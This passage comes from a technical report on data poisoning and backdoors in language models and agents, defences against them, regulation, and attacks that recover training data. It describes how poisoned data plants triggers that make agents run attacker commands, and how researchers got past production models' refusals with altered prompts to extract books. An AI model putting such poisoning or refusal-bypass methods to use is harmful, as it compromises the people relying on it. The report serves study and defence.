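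The required number barely depends on how much clean data there is, but it depends a good deal on the attacker's goal and how the victim trains. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a hidden tool call in an agent with 4 billion parameters. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports much lower numbers for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model. The attack needed 23 poisoned examples for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 for one with 7 billion. A provider therefore can't take 250 as a safety threshold.

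Clean data can help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to produce a backdoor on their own, but produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the model cannot learn whether the behaviour is tied to the trigger or to the task in general. Clean examples without the trigger show that it is tied to the trigger. Screening a dataset one example at a time can therefore misjudge the risk, because the danger of a poisoned example depends partly on the other examples in the dataset.

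An attacker has to write less poisoned data when a model is trained with reinforcement learning. In the version that developers use for mathematics and code, the model produces its own answers and a program checks them. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes a backdoor against safety training that needs only poisoned prompts and has almost no effect on how well the model learns its task.

### Misinformation without a trigger

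An attacker can make a model spread false claims without using a trigger. Alber and colleagues tested this on medical questions in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. The team, from the New York hospital system NYU Langone, was concerned about medical models trained indiscriminately on web text. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, reports that the poisoned models still scored as well on standard language benchmarks.

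The $5 covers only writing the articles. An attacker would also have to get them into someone's training data, a step the experiment skipped by inserting them directly. The effect is also small compared with that of a backdoor that works most of the time, but it appears when someone asks about the subject, so the attacker doesn't have to deliver a trigger to each victim. A hospital that judged the model by its benchmark scores would not have detected the poisoning.

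### Whether later training removes the poison

The evidence conflicts on whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning remove the effects of poisoned web data from a base model. If they did, poisoning the web would be a much smaller threat.

Souly and colleagues took models with the German backdoor and trained them on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples weakened the backdoor considerably in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same kind of training almost eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. However, the researchers knew that the planted behaviour was answering in German and trained against exactly that. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can do this only by luck, or when safety training already covers the behaviour.

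*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested general clean-up training on two small models. The training removed a simple backdoor from one model and reduced its effectiveness to below 5% in the other, but it did not remove triggers that the researchers had optimised to last. Such training may therefore remove a careless attacker's backdoor, even if the developer never detected it, but leave a skilled attacker's in place.

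Graf and colleagues planted comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, so that they made up 0.1% of the training tokens. They then measured how often the model preferred the favoured company. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the poisoning raised this rate by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning but only 2.6 points afterwards. Fine-tuning removed a larger share of the effect in larger models.

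Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. All later training, including fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning, used clean data. The backdoor made the agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the command. With a trigger that can occur in a user's normal work, the final success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%.

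The backdoor hardly showed in the base model and emerged during fine-tuning on clean data, when the model learned to act as an agent. A developer who tested the base model and found nothing could still have ended up with a backdoored agent. The poisoned models also matched clean ones on tests of ability.

It is unclear why the two studies' results differ. One reason may be that a planted preference between companies can show in any conversation about them, whereas a backdoor stays inactive throughout clean fine-tuning, leaving little for the fine-tuning to correct. Both studies used models far smaller than current commercial ones, so neither trend may hold for those.

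The amount of poisoned data also matters. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. By Graf and colleagues' estimate, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to place that many through comment sections. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, which together were about as long as the 250 used in the gibberish experiment. The backdoor then worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run with the rare trigger. That rate may be useful to an attacker who can reach thousands of machines, but it is far below 92.7%. The finding that 250 documents suffice therefore doesn't extend to creating a reliable backdoor in a finished agent.

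### Motive and evidence outside the laboratory

Several kinds of attacker have a motive for poisoning. Graf and colleagues compare it with propaganda. A company might want models to recommend its products, and a government might want them to repeat its version of events. Others might want to make a model useless on some topic. Graf and colleagues expect smaller languages to be at greater risk, because an attacker can more easily supply a noticeable share of all the text in them. Criminals would have more use for a backdoor in an agent that can run commands.

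Poisoning is a slow form of attack. The attacker has to wait for a developer to collect the data, train on it and release the model, and may never learn whether the attack worked. Anthropic argues that access to the training data has always limited attackers more than the number of documents they need, since someone who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer. For medical tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes indirect prompt injection as often more pressing than poisoning. An attacker who can plant text on a web page can use it against today's agents without waiting for the next model.

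People with direct access to training data can poison it more easily. A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples doesn't have to get past crawlers and filters, and a few dozen poisoned examples may be enough. Souly and colleagues mention this kind of infiltration as a possibility but note that its feasibility has been studied less. A provider that fine-tunes a third-party model on a few thousand examples from an outside supplier probably faces more risk from that supplier than from strangers on the web.

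There is little evidence of real attacks. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In one dataset of about three million images, they found one such domain, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. They also checked a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. The search covered one method and two datasets and ended in 2022, so it is weak evidence about later years or other methods. Criminals were already buying expired domains for other purposes, such as spreading malware, so the skills exist. IBM's 2025 survey recorded some data poisoning, but it relied on companies' own reports.

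Confirmed cases would probably be rare even if some attacks had succeeded, because successful attacks can be hard to notice. A backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, and a slight bias towards one company looks like an ordinary quirk of the model.

Anthropic nevertheless thinks that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first and the defender can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. Developers lose that advantage if they have not kept the data, or if they bought the model from someone who won't show them the data. Even with the data, they may find the poison hard to recognise. The most effective documents in the experiment by Hu and colleagues read like ordinary technical prose.

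## Training-data integrity and the origin of models

To prevent a model from being poisoned, developers need to establish the integrity, provenance and harmlessness of its training data. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data since a given point, usually its collection. Provenance means that the developer knows where the data came from and who has handled it. Harmlessness means that training on the data will not teach the model behaviour that an attacker wants. A dataset can be unchanged and fully traceable but still poisoned if an attacker wrote it.

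### What hashes and signatures prove

Suppose a contractor labels 5,000 scans for a hospital, which stores a hash of the files on delivery. The hash establishes integrity, because it will no longer match if someone later alters a label. A digital signature also helps with provenance, because it shows that the holder of a particular key vouched for this version, but it doesn't show where the signer got the data. If an employee of the contractor deliberately mislabelled 40 scans before delivery, the hash will still match and the signature will still be valid.

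Signatures are more informative when everyone who handles the data signs it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in four countries, recommends signing the original data, having each person who revises it sign the revision, and keeping all of this in a ledger that nobody can edit. If the ledger fails its certificate check, the developer should abort the training run. Such a ledger can show who introduced a poisoned example and what else that person handled, but only after somebody has recognised the example as poisoned. Content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, have a similar limit. According to the guidance, they do not tell a reader whether the content is "true".

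Hashes would stop the attack through expired web domains described earlier. The publisher of an image list would add a hash for each picture, and anyone downloading the pictures would discard those that no longer match. According to Carlini and colleagues, every large-scale dataset of the preceding decade lacked this protection, and three more appeared without it after they had publicised the attack. Publishers left hashes out because a hash also changes when a website only resizes or recompresses a picture. Enforcing hashes on one dataset, CC-3M, would have cut it to a third of its size. The makers of LAION-400M therefore provided optional hashes.

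For Wikipedia, the NSA guidance suggests copying the articles in random order, or freezing edits until volunteers have reviewed them. Ordinary web crawls are harder to protect because there is no trusted original to hash, so the guidance suggests relying on consensus. A developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. That rule would exclude most of what makes the web useful for training, since a great deal of good text appears only once. The guidance advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it for now, but few developers of large language models could follow that advice.

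### Searching the data for poison

Deduplication removes repeated examples, including near-copies that differ only in formatting or a few words. Developers do it mainly to improve the model, but it also works against an attacker who plants the same text hundreds of times. An attacker can easily evade it by generating thousands of different texts, as in the vaccine experiment. Quality filters remove obvious gibberish but let through well-written poisoned text.

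Outlier detection looks for examples that differ statistically from the rest. A picture of a 7 labelled as a 1 may stand out among the real 1s. A backdoored picture is often less conspicuous to simple checks, so spectral detection examines how a trained model represents the pictures internally. For each example i with a given label, it computes

score(i) = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

where hᵢ is the list of numbers that an inner layer of the model produces for the example, h̄ is the average of these lists over all examples with that label, and v is the direction in which they vary most. If 5% of the "speed limit" pictures are really stop signs with a yellow sticker, the difference between them and the genuine ones may account for much of the variation, and they get high scores. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and trains again.

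This takes at least one extra training run, and the poisoned group must be large enough to influence v. It suits a classifier trained on a few thousand images much better than a language model, where the poison may be a tiny share of the corpus.

The NSA guidance of May 2025 also proposes adding clean data until the model "forgets" the poisoned examples. It predates the 250-document experiments by Souly and colleagues. More clean data may still help against poison without a trigger, but a provider should not count on it against backdoors.

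### Training on separate slices and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that does not require identifying the poisoned examples. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k slices. The developer trains a separate model on each slice, and the k models then vote on every new input. An attacker who inserts one example changes one slice and therefore at most one vote. The rule must depend only on the example's content, because if the developer assigned examples to slices in turn, one insertion could move all the later ones into different slices.

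Take 1,000 models that vote on a scan, with 620 voting "benign" and 380 voting "tumour". In the worst case, each poisoned example turns a "benign" vote into a "tumour" vote, which narrows the gap by two. The attacker therefore needs

(620 − 380) / 2 = 120

poisoned examples to produce a tie at 500 votes each. The guarantee is 120 if the system's fixed rule for ties favours "benign" and 119 if it favours "tumour". Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion and can affect two slices, so the vote withstands only about 60 alterations.

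The guarantee covers every kind of poison, including kinds not yet invented. The developer does not need a clean copy of the data. With this vote, up to 120 poisoned insertions already in the training set cannot have changed the answer. But the guarantee can be as strong for a wrong answer as for a right one, and it varies by input. A vote of 510 to 490, for example, withstands only ten insertions.

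The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model sees so little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photos in ten categories. The guarantee below is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and protected. The training time is the reported time per slice multiplied by the number of slices.

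| Dataset | Slices | Accuracy | Guarantee | Training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 5.0 hours |

With 1,000 slices, each CIFAR-10 model learns from about 50 photos and classifies only 23% of images correctly on its own. An ordinary network trained on all the photos gets more than 90% right. Training computation rises less than one might expect, since each model has little to learn from, but running the system takes many times more computation because all 1,000 models must process every input.

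The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is much better when the attacker can change only the labels. All the models can then learn general features from all the unlabelled photos, and only the labels are split into slices. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 slices, this method was 89.0% accurate and withstood 392 false labels. It would suit a hospital that trusts its own scans but pays outsiders to label them. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves on this method by calculating how many false labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to flip its vote. This gives strong guarantees with fewer slices.

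Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the method to language models. They divided 50,000 examples of an agent calling tools into 500 slices and fine-tuned a copy of a small model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The copies' combined vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On a single GPU, the response time rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running the copies in parallel would reduce it but would require far more hardware.

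Voting can also help against attacks too large for its guarantee to cover. In another of their experiments, the attack manipulated 10% of the human preference data, far more than the 20 slices could provably withstand. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, and voting cut this to 5.7%.

The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning examples. All 500 copies in the tool-calling experiment started from the same base model, so a backdoor already in that model could affect every copy's vote.

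### Model files that run code

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes between ordinary malware that a downloaded model's file may contain and a backdoor that may be in its weights.

The malware problem comes largely from pickle, a common format for saving Python objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that the computer runs while loading it, so an engineer can lose control of a machine before using the model. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports that people have found numerous malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Hugging Face scans uploads against lists of permitted and forbidden operations, but such lists are never complete.

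*PickleBall* (2025) offers a more secure way to load pickle files. A simpler solution is to refuse them and use a format such as safetensors, which stores the weights as plain numbers and cannot run code when loaded. This fixes the malware problem about as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, but it does not protect against backdoors, because they are stored in the weights themselves.

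### Finding a backdoor in finished weights

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme that started work in 2020 under IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods.

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. A detector might compare the eigenvalues of the weight matrices, which summarise how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs, with those of models known to be clean or poisoned. This is fast, but it needs reference models and becomes less reliable as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computation but was arguably the more successful method in the programme's competitions, especially on larger models.

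Both methods can raise false alarms. A clean model may have learned to recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on, so a patch of grass works rather like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call such features "natural" trojans. Attackers can exploit them too, so they may still be worth fixing.

In one round of tests on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean from poisoned models perfectly, but every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators then tried the detectors on 12 models, some with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely, falling to roughly the level of random guessing in the worst case. An attacker who accepts a backdoor that sometimes fails may therefore escape detection. The evidence for this is limited, because 12 models is a small sample and weaker triggers made little difference in an earlier round on question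 answering.

Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to leak the poisoned examples in particular. Microsoft's scanner uses this to search for backdoor triggers. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat and looks for recurring fragments in the output. It then tests whether a fragment draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output unusually predictable, as a trigger would. The scanner gives the auditor a ranked list of suspected triggers.

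*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These results are encouraging, but with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 20%. The scanner is also weaker against backdoors whose output varies, such as one that makes a model write insecure code. It requires the model's weights, so a company that uses a model only through an online interface can't run it.

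Inputs other than the exact trigger can also activate a backdoor. Microsoft found that a fragment of the trigger is often enough, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that quite different words could activate the same backdoor. This makes a search easier, because the auditor need not guess the exact phrase, but it also means that blocking the known trigger does not fix the model. A search can also give an auditor grounds for suspicion without proof. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) led to words such as "deploy" when the trigger was "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, but none of the words it listed first activated the backdoor.

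### Removing it

Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. Fine-tuning, cutting out suspect connections, or training a new model to imitate the old one can weaken a backdoor, but the defender cannot be sure that nothing is left. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of ordinary safety training failed to remove planted behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a more specialised technique improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. This technique trains the model to behave well while its internal activity is deliberately disturbed.

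One difficulty is that recognising a trigger and acting on it can involve different parts of a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the models' internal activity down into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while suppressing certain others stopped it. Unlike a company that downloads a model, the researchers knew the trigger and the behaviour from the start.

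It may be more practical to leave the backdoor in place and detect when it is triggered, so that the system could withhold the output. In controlled experiments cited in the *Compositional Threat Analysis*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity ranked cases where it was about to misbehave above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. Reese and colleagues also found such classifiers effective, though how effective depended on how the backdoor had been trained in. None of this research establishes that a model is clean, and the tests mostly involved models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A provider choosing a base model still has to rely heavily on who made it. The NSA guidance recommends asking the maker to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data, but this certification doesn't cover compromised data the maker failed to notice.

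### Article 10 and the ETSI standard

Article 10 of the AI Act governs the data used to develop high-risk systems, but it does not mention poisoning. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers to manage their training, validation and testing data to suit the system's purpose. They must address the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, the assumptions behind it, possible biases, and gaps that would prevent compliance. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors", although the Commission's own summary omits that qualification. It must also fit the setting in which people will use the system, such as a particular region or group.

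According to the recital, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* page, the legislators wanted high-quality data so that a system would perform safely and as intended, and would not become a source of discrimination. They were thinking mainly of data that is bad by accident. If a recruitment tool learns from a company's past hires and few of them were women, the imbalance runs through the whole dataset and simple statistics reveal it. But only one example in 100,000 may be poisoned, and a backdoor leaves those statistics almost unchanged. Each poisoned example may even be accurate and correctly labelled.

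Article 10 is still useful for security. A provider that documents the origin and labelling of its data has much of what it needs to investigate an attack, and a bias check might reveal poisoned data meant to disadvantage a particular group. But security filtering can also make the data less representative. For example, an outlier filter that removes suspicious CVs may remove applicants with unusual careers or foreign qualifications. Providers should therefore check whom a security filter excludes before relying on it.

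The article is also poorly suited to downloaded models. Its criteria apply to datasets, and it doesn't require providers to inspect acquired weights or scan model files. It doesn't specify what providers should do when they build on a model whose training data they have never seen.

Unlike Article 10, ETSI's December 2025 standard on AI security addresses poisoning directly. It requires source records that let a developer trace an attack discovered only after training. Suppose researchers report in 2028 that an attacker controlled a website from March to June 2026. A developer that recorded web addresses and collection times can check within hours whether it collected anything from the site in those months. Recording the source only as "public web data" would make this check impossible, though that might pass as a description of origin under Article 10.

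The standard also requires developers to repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback. Anyone who uses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, and put mitigating controls in place. Developers and operators must also rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, although a backdoored model would probably pass them.

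Good records let a developer identify which data to remove before retraining a poisoned model. A web address and collection date identify a page but do not preserve its contents, so developers who want to know whether the page was already poisoned when they collected it also need to keep a copy.

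## Model inversion and other attacks that recover training data

Attackers can recover parts of the training data from a trained model, even if the developer keeps the data secure. The AI Act calls such attacks "confidentiality attacks", and researchers distinguish several types by what the attacker starts with and what the attacker learns.

| Attack | The attacker starts with | The attacker learns |
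|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | The model and one of its labels, such as a person's name | What the training examples with that label look like |
| Attribute inference | The model and part of someone's record | A missing, sensitive part of the record |
| Membership inference | The model and a complete record | Whether that record was in the training data |
| Extraction of memorised text | A language model and a prompt | A passage of the training data, nearly word for word |
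| Model extraction | Permission to query the model | The model's parameters, or a working imitation |

The names of these attacks overlap. The survey *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) treats model inversion and attribute inference together, and the first attack called model inversion inferred a single missing value. Prompt injection can also expose confidential data, but mostly documents and messages that the system can open while in use rather than training data.

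Unlike the other attacks, model extraction targets the model itself. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) describes it as inferring a model's parameters or features in order to replicate it. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications with a weighted sum of 20 figures plus a constant. If the bank returns exact scores, an attacker can solve for the 20 weights and the constant with 21 well-chosen queries. To copy a large neural network, an attacker would instead train an imitation on its answers. An exact copy makes the other attacks easier, as published weights do, but an imitation may lack the original's traces of individual records.

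### Inferring a gene from a drug dose

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced model inversion using the example of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of their genes, and a wrong dose can cause a stroke or uncontrolled bleeding. Medical researchers therefore publish formulas that predict the dose from a patient's age, height, weight, other medicines and genetic markers. They often keep the patient records behind them private, but anyone can use the formulas.

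The attacker in the study knows a patient's actual dose and some background facts, and wants to know which of three variants of a gene called VKORC1 the patient has. The attack tries each variant v in the formula and scores it:

score(v) = p(v) · err(y, f(v, k))

Here p(v) is the share of patients with that variant, k stands for the known facts, f(v, k) is the dose the formula predicts, and y is the actual dose. The function err gives the likelihood that the formula misses by that much, usually taken from a bell curve. Take a patient on 21 mg a week and a formula with a typical error of 10 mg (all the figures here are invented):

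| Variant | Share of patients | Predicted dose | err | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 42 mg | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| A/G | 36% | 31 mg | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| A/A | 28% | 22 mg | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The attacker picks A/A, although its score is only about 52% of the total. The attack never needs to look inside the model.

Fredrikson and colleagues built their formula from the records of 2,644 patients. The attack identified the right variant up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for an attacker who always guessed the most common one. A model trained on the patient records specifically to predict the variant was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack.

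### Reconstructing a face

Trying every possibility works for three gene variants but not for a photograph with 10,304 pixels. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), replaced the exhaustive list with a search. They attacked face recognition models, which take a photograph and return a confidence score for each person they know. The attacker has a name and looks for the image x that minimises

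1 − score_name(x)

Inversion keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the image, the reverse of what happens in training. The program starts with a blank image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, and shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. It repeats this up to 5,000 times. For the most complex of the three models, the program also removed noise and sharpened the image along the way.

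The training set contained seven photographs of each of 40 people. Paid online workers were shown the reconstructions and asked to pick the person out of five photographs or say that the person was not there. For the simplest model, a reconstruction took 1.4 seconds on average, and the workers were right about 75% of the time overall and up to 87% of the time when the person was among the five. Random guessing would have been right less than 20% of the time. The two more complex models produced blurrier faces, and the workers were less accurate with them, though still at least twice as accurate as guessing.

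These attacks used the model's internal details to calculate the direction of each step. An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate that direction, which takes about two queries per pixel, or roughly 20,600 per step. At 70 milliseconds per query, one step takes 24 minutes. Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that attacking either of the more complex models this way would take 50 to 80 days.

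For several years, it was unclear whether inversion would work on realistic neural networks. In *The Secret Revealer*, Jia and colleagues judged that earlier attacks had produced no convincing results even on simple networks. They reported high success rates with a generative attack, which searches only among the pictures that an image generator can produce. This keeps the search from ending in meaningless noise that happens to score well. But a sharp, lifelike face is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks, because the generator would produce one even if the model had leaked nothing.

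### A person, an average or a fact about everyone

How much inversion reveals about an individual depends on what each label stands for. The image that a model scores highest for a label is closer to an average, or a caricature, of everything with that label than to any single record. If the label is "tumour" and the model learned from scans of 5,000 patients, the result may resemble a tumour without resembling any patient's scan, so critics can object that inversion doesn't recover anybody's record. That objection is much weaker when each label stands for one person. An average of seven photographs of the same woman is still a picture of her, and the workers in the experiment matched the reconstructions with photographs that the models had not trained on.

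The warfarin attack faces a different version of the objection, because the link between the gene and the dose is a fact of human biology. A good dosing formula lets an attacker infer the gene variant of any patient whose dose is known, so leaving a patient's record out of the study would do little to protect that patient.

Fredrikson and colleagues replied that their attack was 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, so the formula did leak something about those patients in particular. This is correct, but 4% is small compared with the total gain of 22 percentage points, so most of what the attacker learned was about the population as a whole.

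The 2015 study's results on decision trees are a stronger reply. These models sort people by a series of questions, and the commercial platform that hosted them published how many training examples had followed each path. Two of the trees were trained on surveys with intimate questions, such as whether the respondent had been unfaithful in marriage. The attack that used the path counts inferred the sensitive answers with no false positives for people known to be in the training data, but was much less precise for everyone else. If the counts show that only three respondents match a man's known answers and all three admitted an affair, they reveal his answer, just as the two salary averages revealed the pay of the employee who left.

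Both kinds of inference can hurt people, but they need different remedies. Changing the training method can reduce what a model reveals about individual training records, but it can't hide a general fact that the model is meant to learn. In that case, the only protection may be to restrict who can use the model.

### Comparing models trained with and without a record

The mere fact that a person's record was in a model's training data can be sensitive. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour has HIV. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues carried out such attacks using only queries to the model in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They trained a second model to tell from the first model's answers whether a record had been in its training data, and tested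 the attack on models built with commercial services, including Google's.

One of the strongest current methods, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, measures the difference that a single record makes. The attacker trains many "reference" models that resemble the target, each on a random half of a large pool of data. Any given record is then in the training data of about half of them. The attacker compares the target model's loss on the record with the losses of both groups:

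ratio = p(loss | trained with the record) / p(loss | trained without it)

Suppose the models trained with the record have an average loss of 2.1, the others average 2.4, and both groups vary around their average by about 0.2. If the target's loss is 2.0, that value is about 6.5 times as likely with the record as without it. The attacker sets a threshold for this ratio and classifies every record with a higher ratio as a member. A high threshold produces few false positives but misses most members.

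Training even one large language model is expensive, so for years nobody had tried this attack on such models at scale. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

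Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model and was 0.553 for the largest. Repetition made the attack much stronger, and the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers trained one model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. A small medical dataset that a hospital uses repeatedly in fine-tuning is therefore probably more exposed than a web page that a model processed once. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how vulnerable a text was to membership inference and how easily they could extract it, so a developer has to test for both.

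Some earlier studies reported an AUC of around 0.8 from attacks that used much less compute. Many of these studies compared texts from before a model's training cut-off with later ones, and an attack can distinguish those by topic or style without detecting whether a text was in the training data.

### Text that language models repeat

Language models are trained on text and produce text, so they can leak their training data by repeating it. In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages word for word, some of them rare or sensitive (*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*). Later work, summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), found that extraction becomes easier as models grow and as passages recur more often in the data. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered training data from an early version of ChatGPT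 with simple, repetitive prompts that got around its safety training.

The standard test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the probability of this instead of trying it once:

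p = p₁ · p₂ · … · p₅₀

where each factor is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Even if every factor were 90%, the product would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which means that one attempt in a thousand would reproduce it.

They applied the test to 200 books and 14 models with published weights, moving through each book ten characters at a time. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the first few words of that Harry Potter novel, it reproduced nearly the whole book.

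Commercial services add refusals and filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether these prevent extraction, using four models that were on the market in August and September 2025 and that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers supplied the opening of a book, asked the model to continue it word for word, and then kept asking for more. When a model refused, they sent randomly altered versions of the request until one got through. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

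| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them by overall risk. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. When the researchers checked again after a 90-day disclosure period, the method still worked on some systems.

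These books are unusual training data because copies and quotations of a bestseller are all over the web, while a patient's letter may appear only once. The researchers also knew how each book began and could check the output against the original. Someone looking for personal data often has neither advantage and may not be able to tell a real record from an invented one. The results show that models can store long texts and that refusals don't reliably prevent their extraction, but not how likely a hospital's records are to leak.

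A match between the output and the training data can also be a coincidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises a study that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from fine-tuned models. That study counted every match of five or more words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also generated about 100 times as much text as each book contains, and in that much fluent English, many five-word phrases will match by chance. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can make a model output memorised text, and cites an earlier experiment that recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT this way.

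Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, replace the fixed minimum with a comparison. They give the model similar passages that cannot have been in its training data and see how readily it produces those. If m of N such passages score at least as high as the suspected one, then

p-value = (1 + m) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 comparison passages scores as high as the tested passage, the p-value is 0.001, which is strong evidence of memorisation. The comparison matters most for short texts. OLMo 2 32B completed 7.54% of ten-token passages from its training data, but it also completed comparable new passages at about 24% of that rate, because the text was predictable.

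This matters for personal data, which often takes up far fewer than 50 tokens. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the model would be to produce the text without having memorised it. A stranger's phone number is nearly impossible to guess, so even a short exact match can be convincing. A match on an email address made up of someone's name and employer is much weaker evidence.

The same research distinguishes memorisation from practical risk. Llama 3.1 70B had a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ of generating some passages from books, yet these passages were clearly distinguishable from text it had never seen. The model had memorised them, but nobody could make enough attempts to see one appear.

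### What differential privacy guarantees

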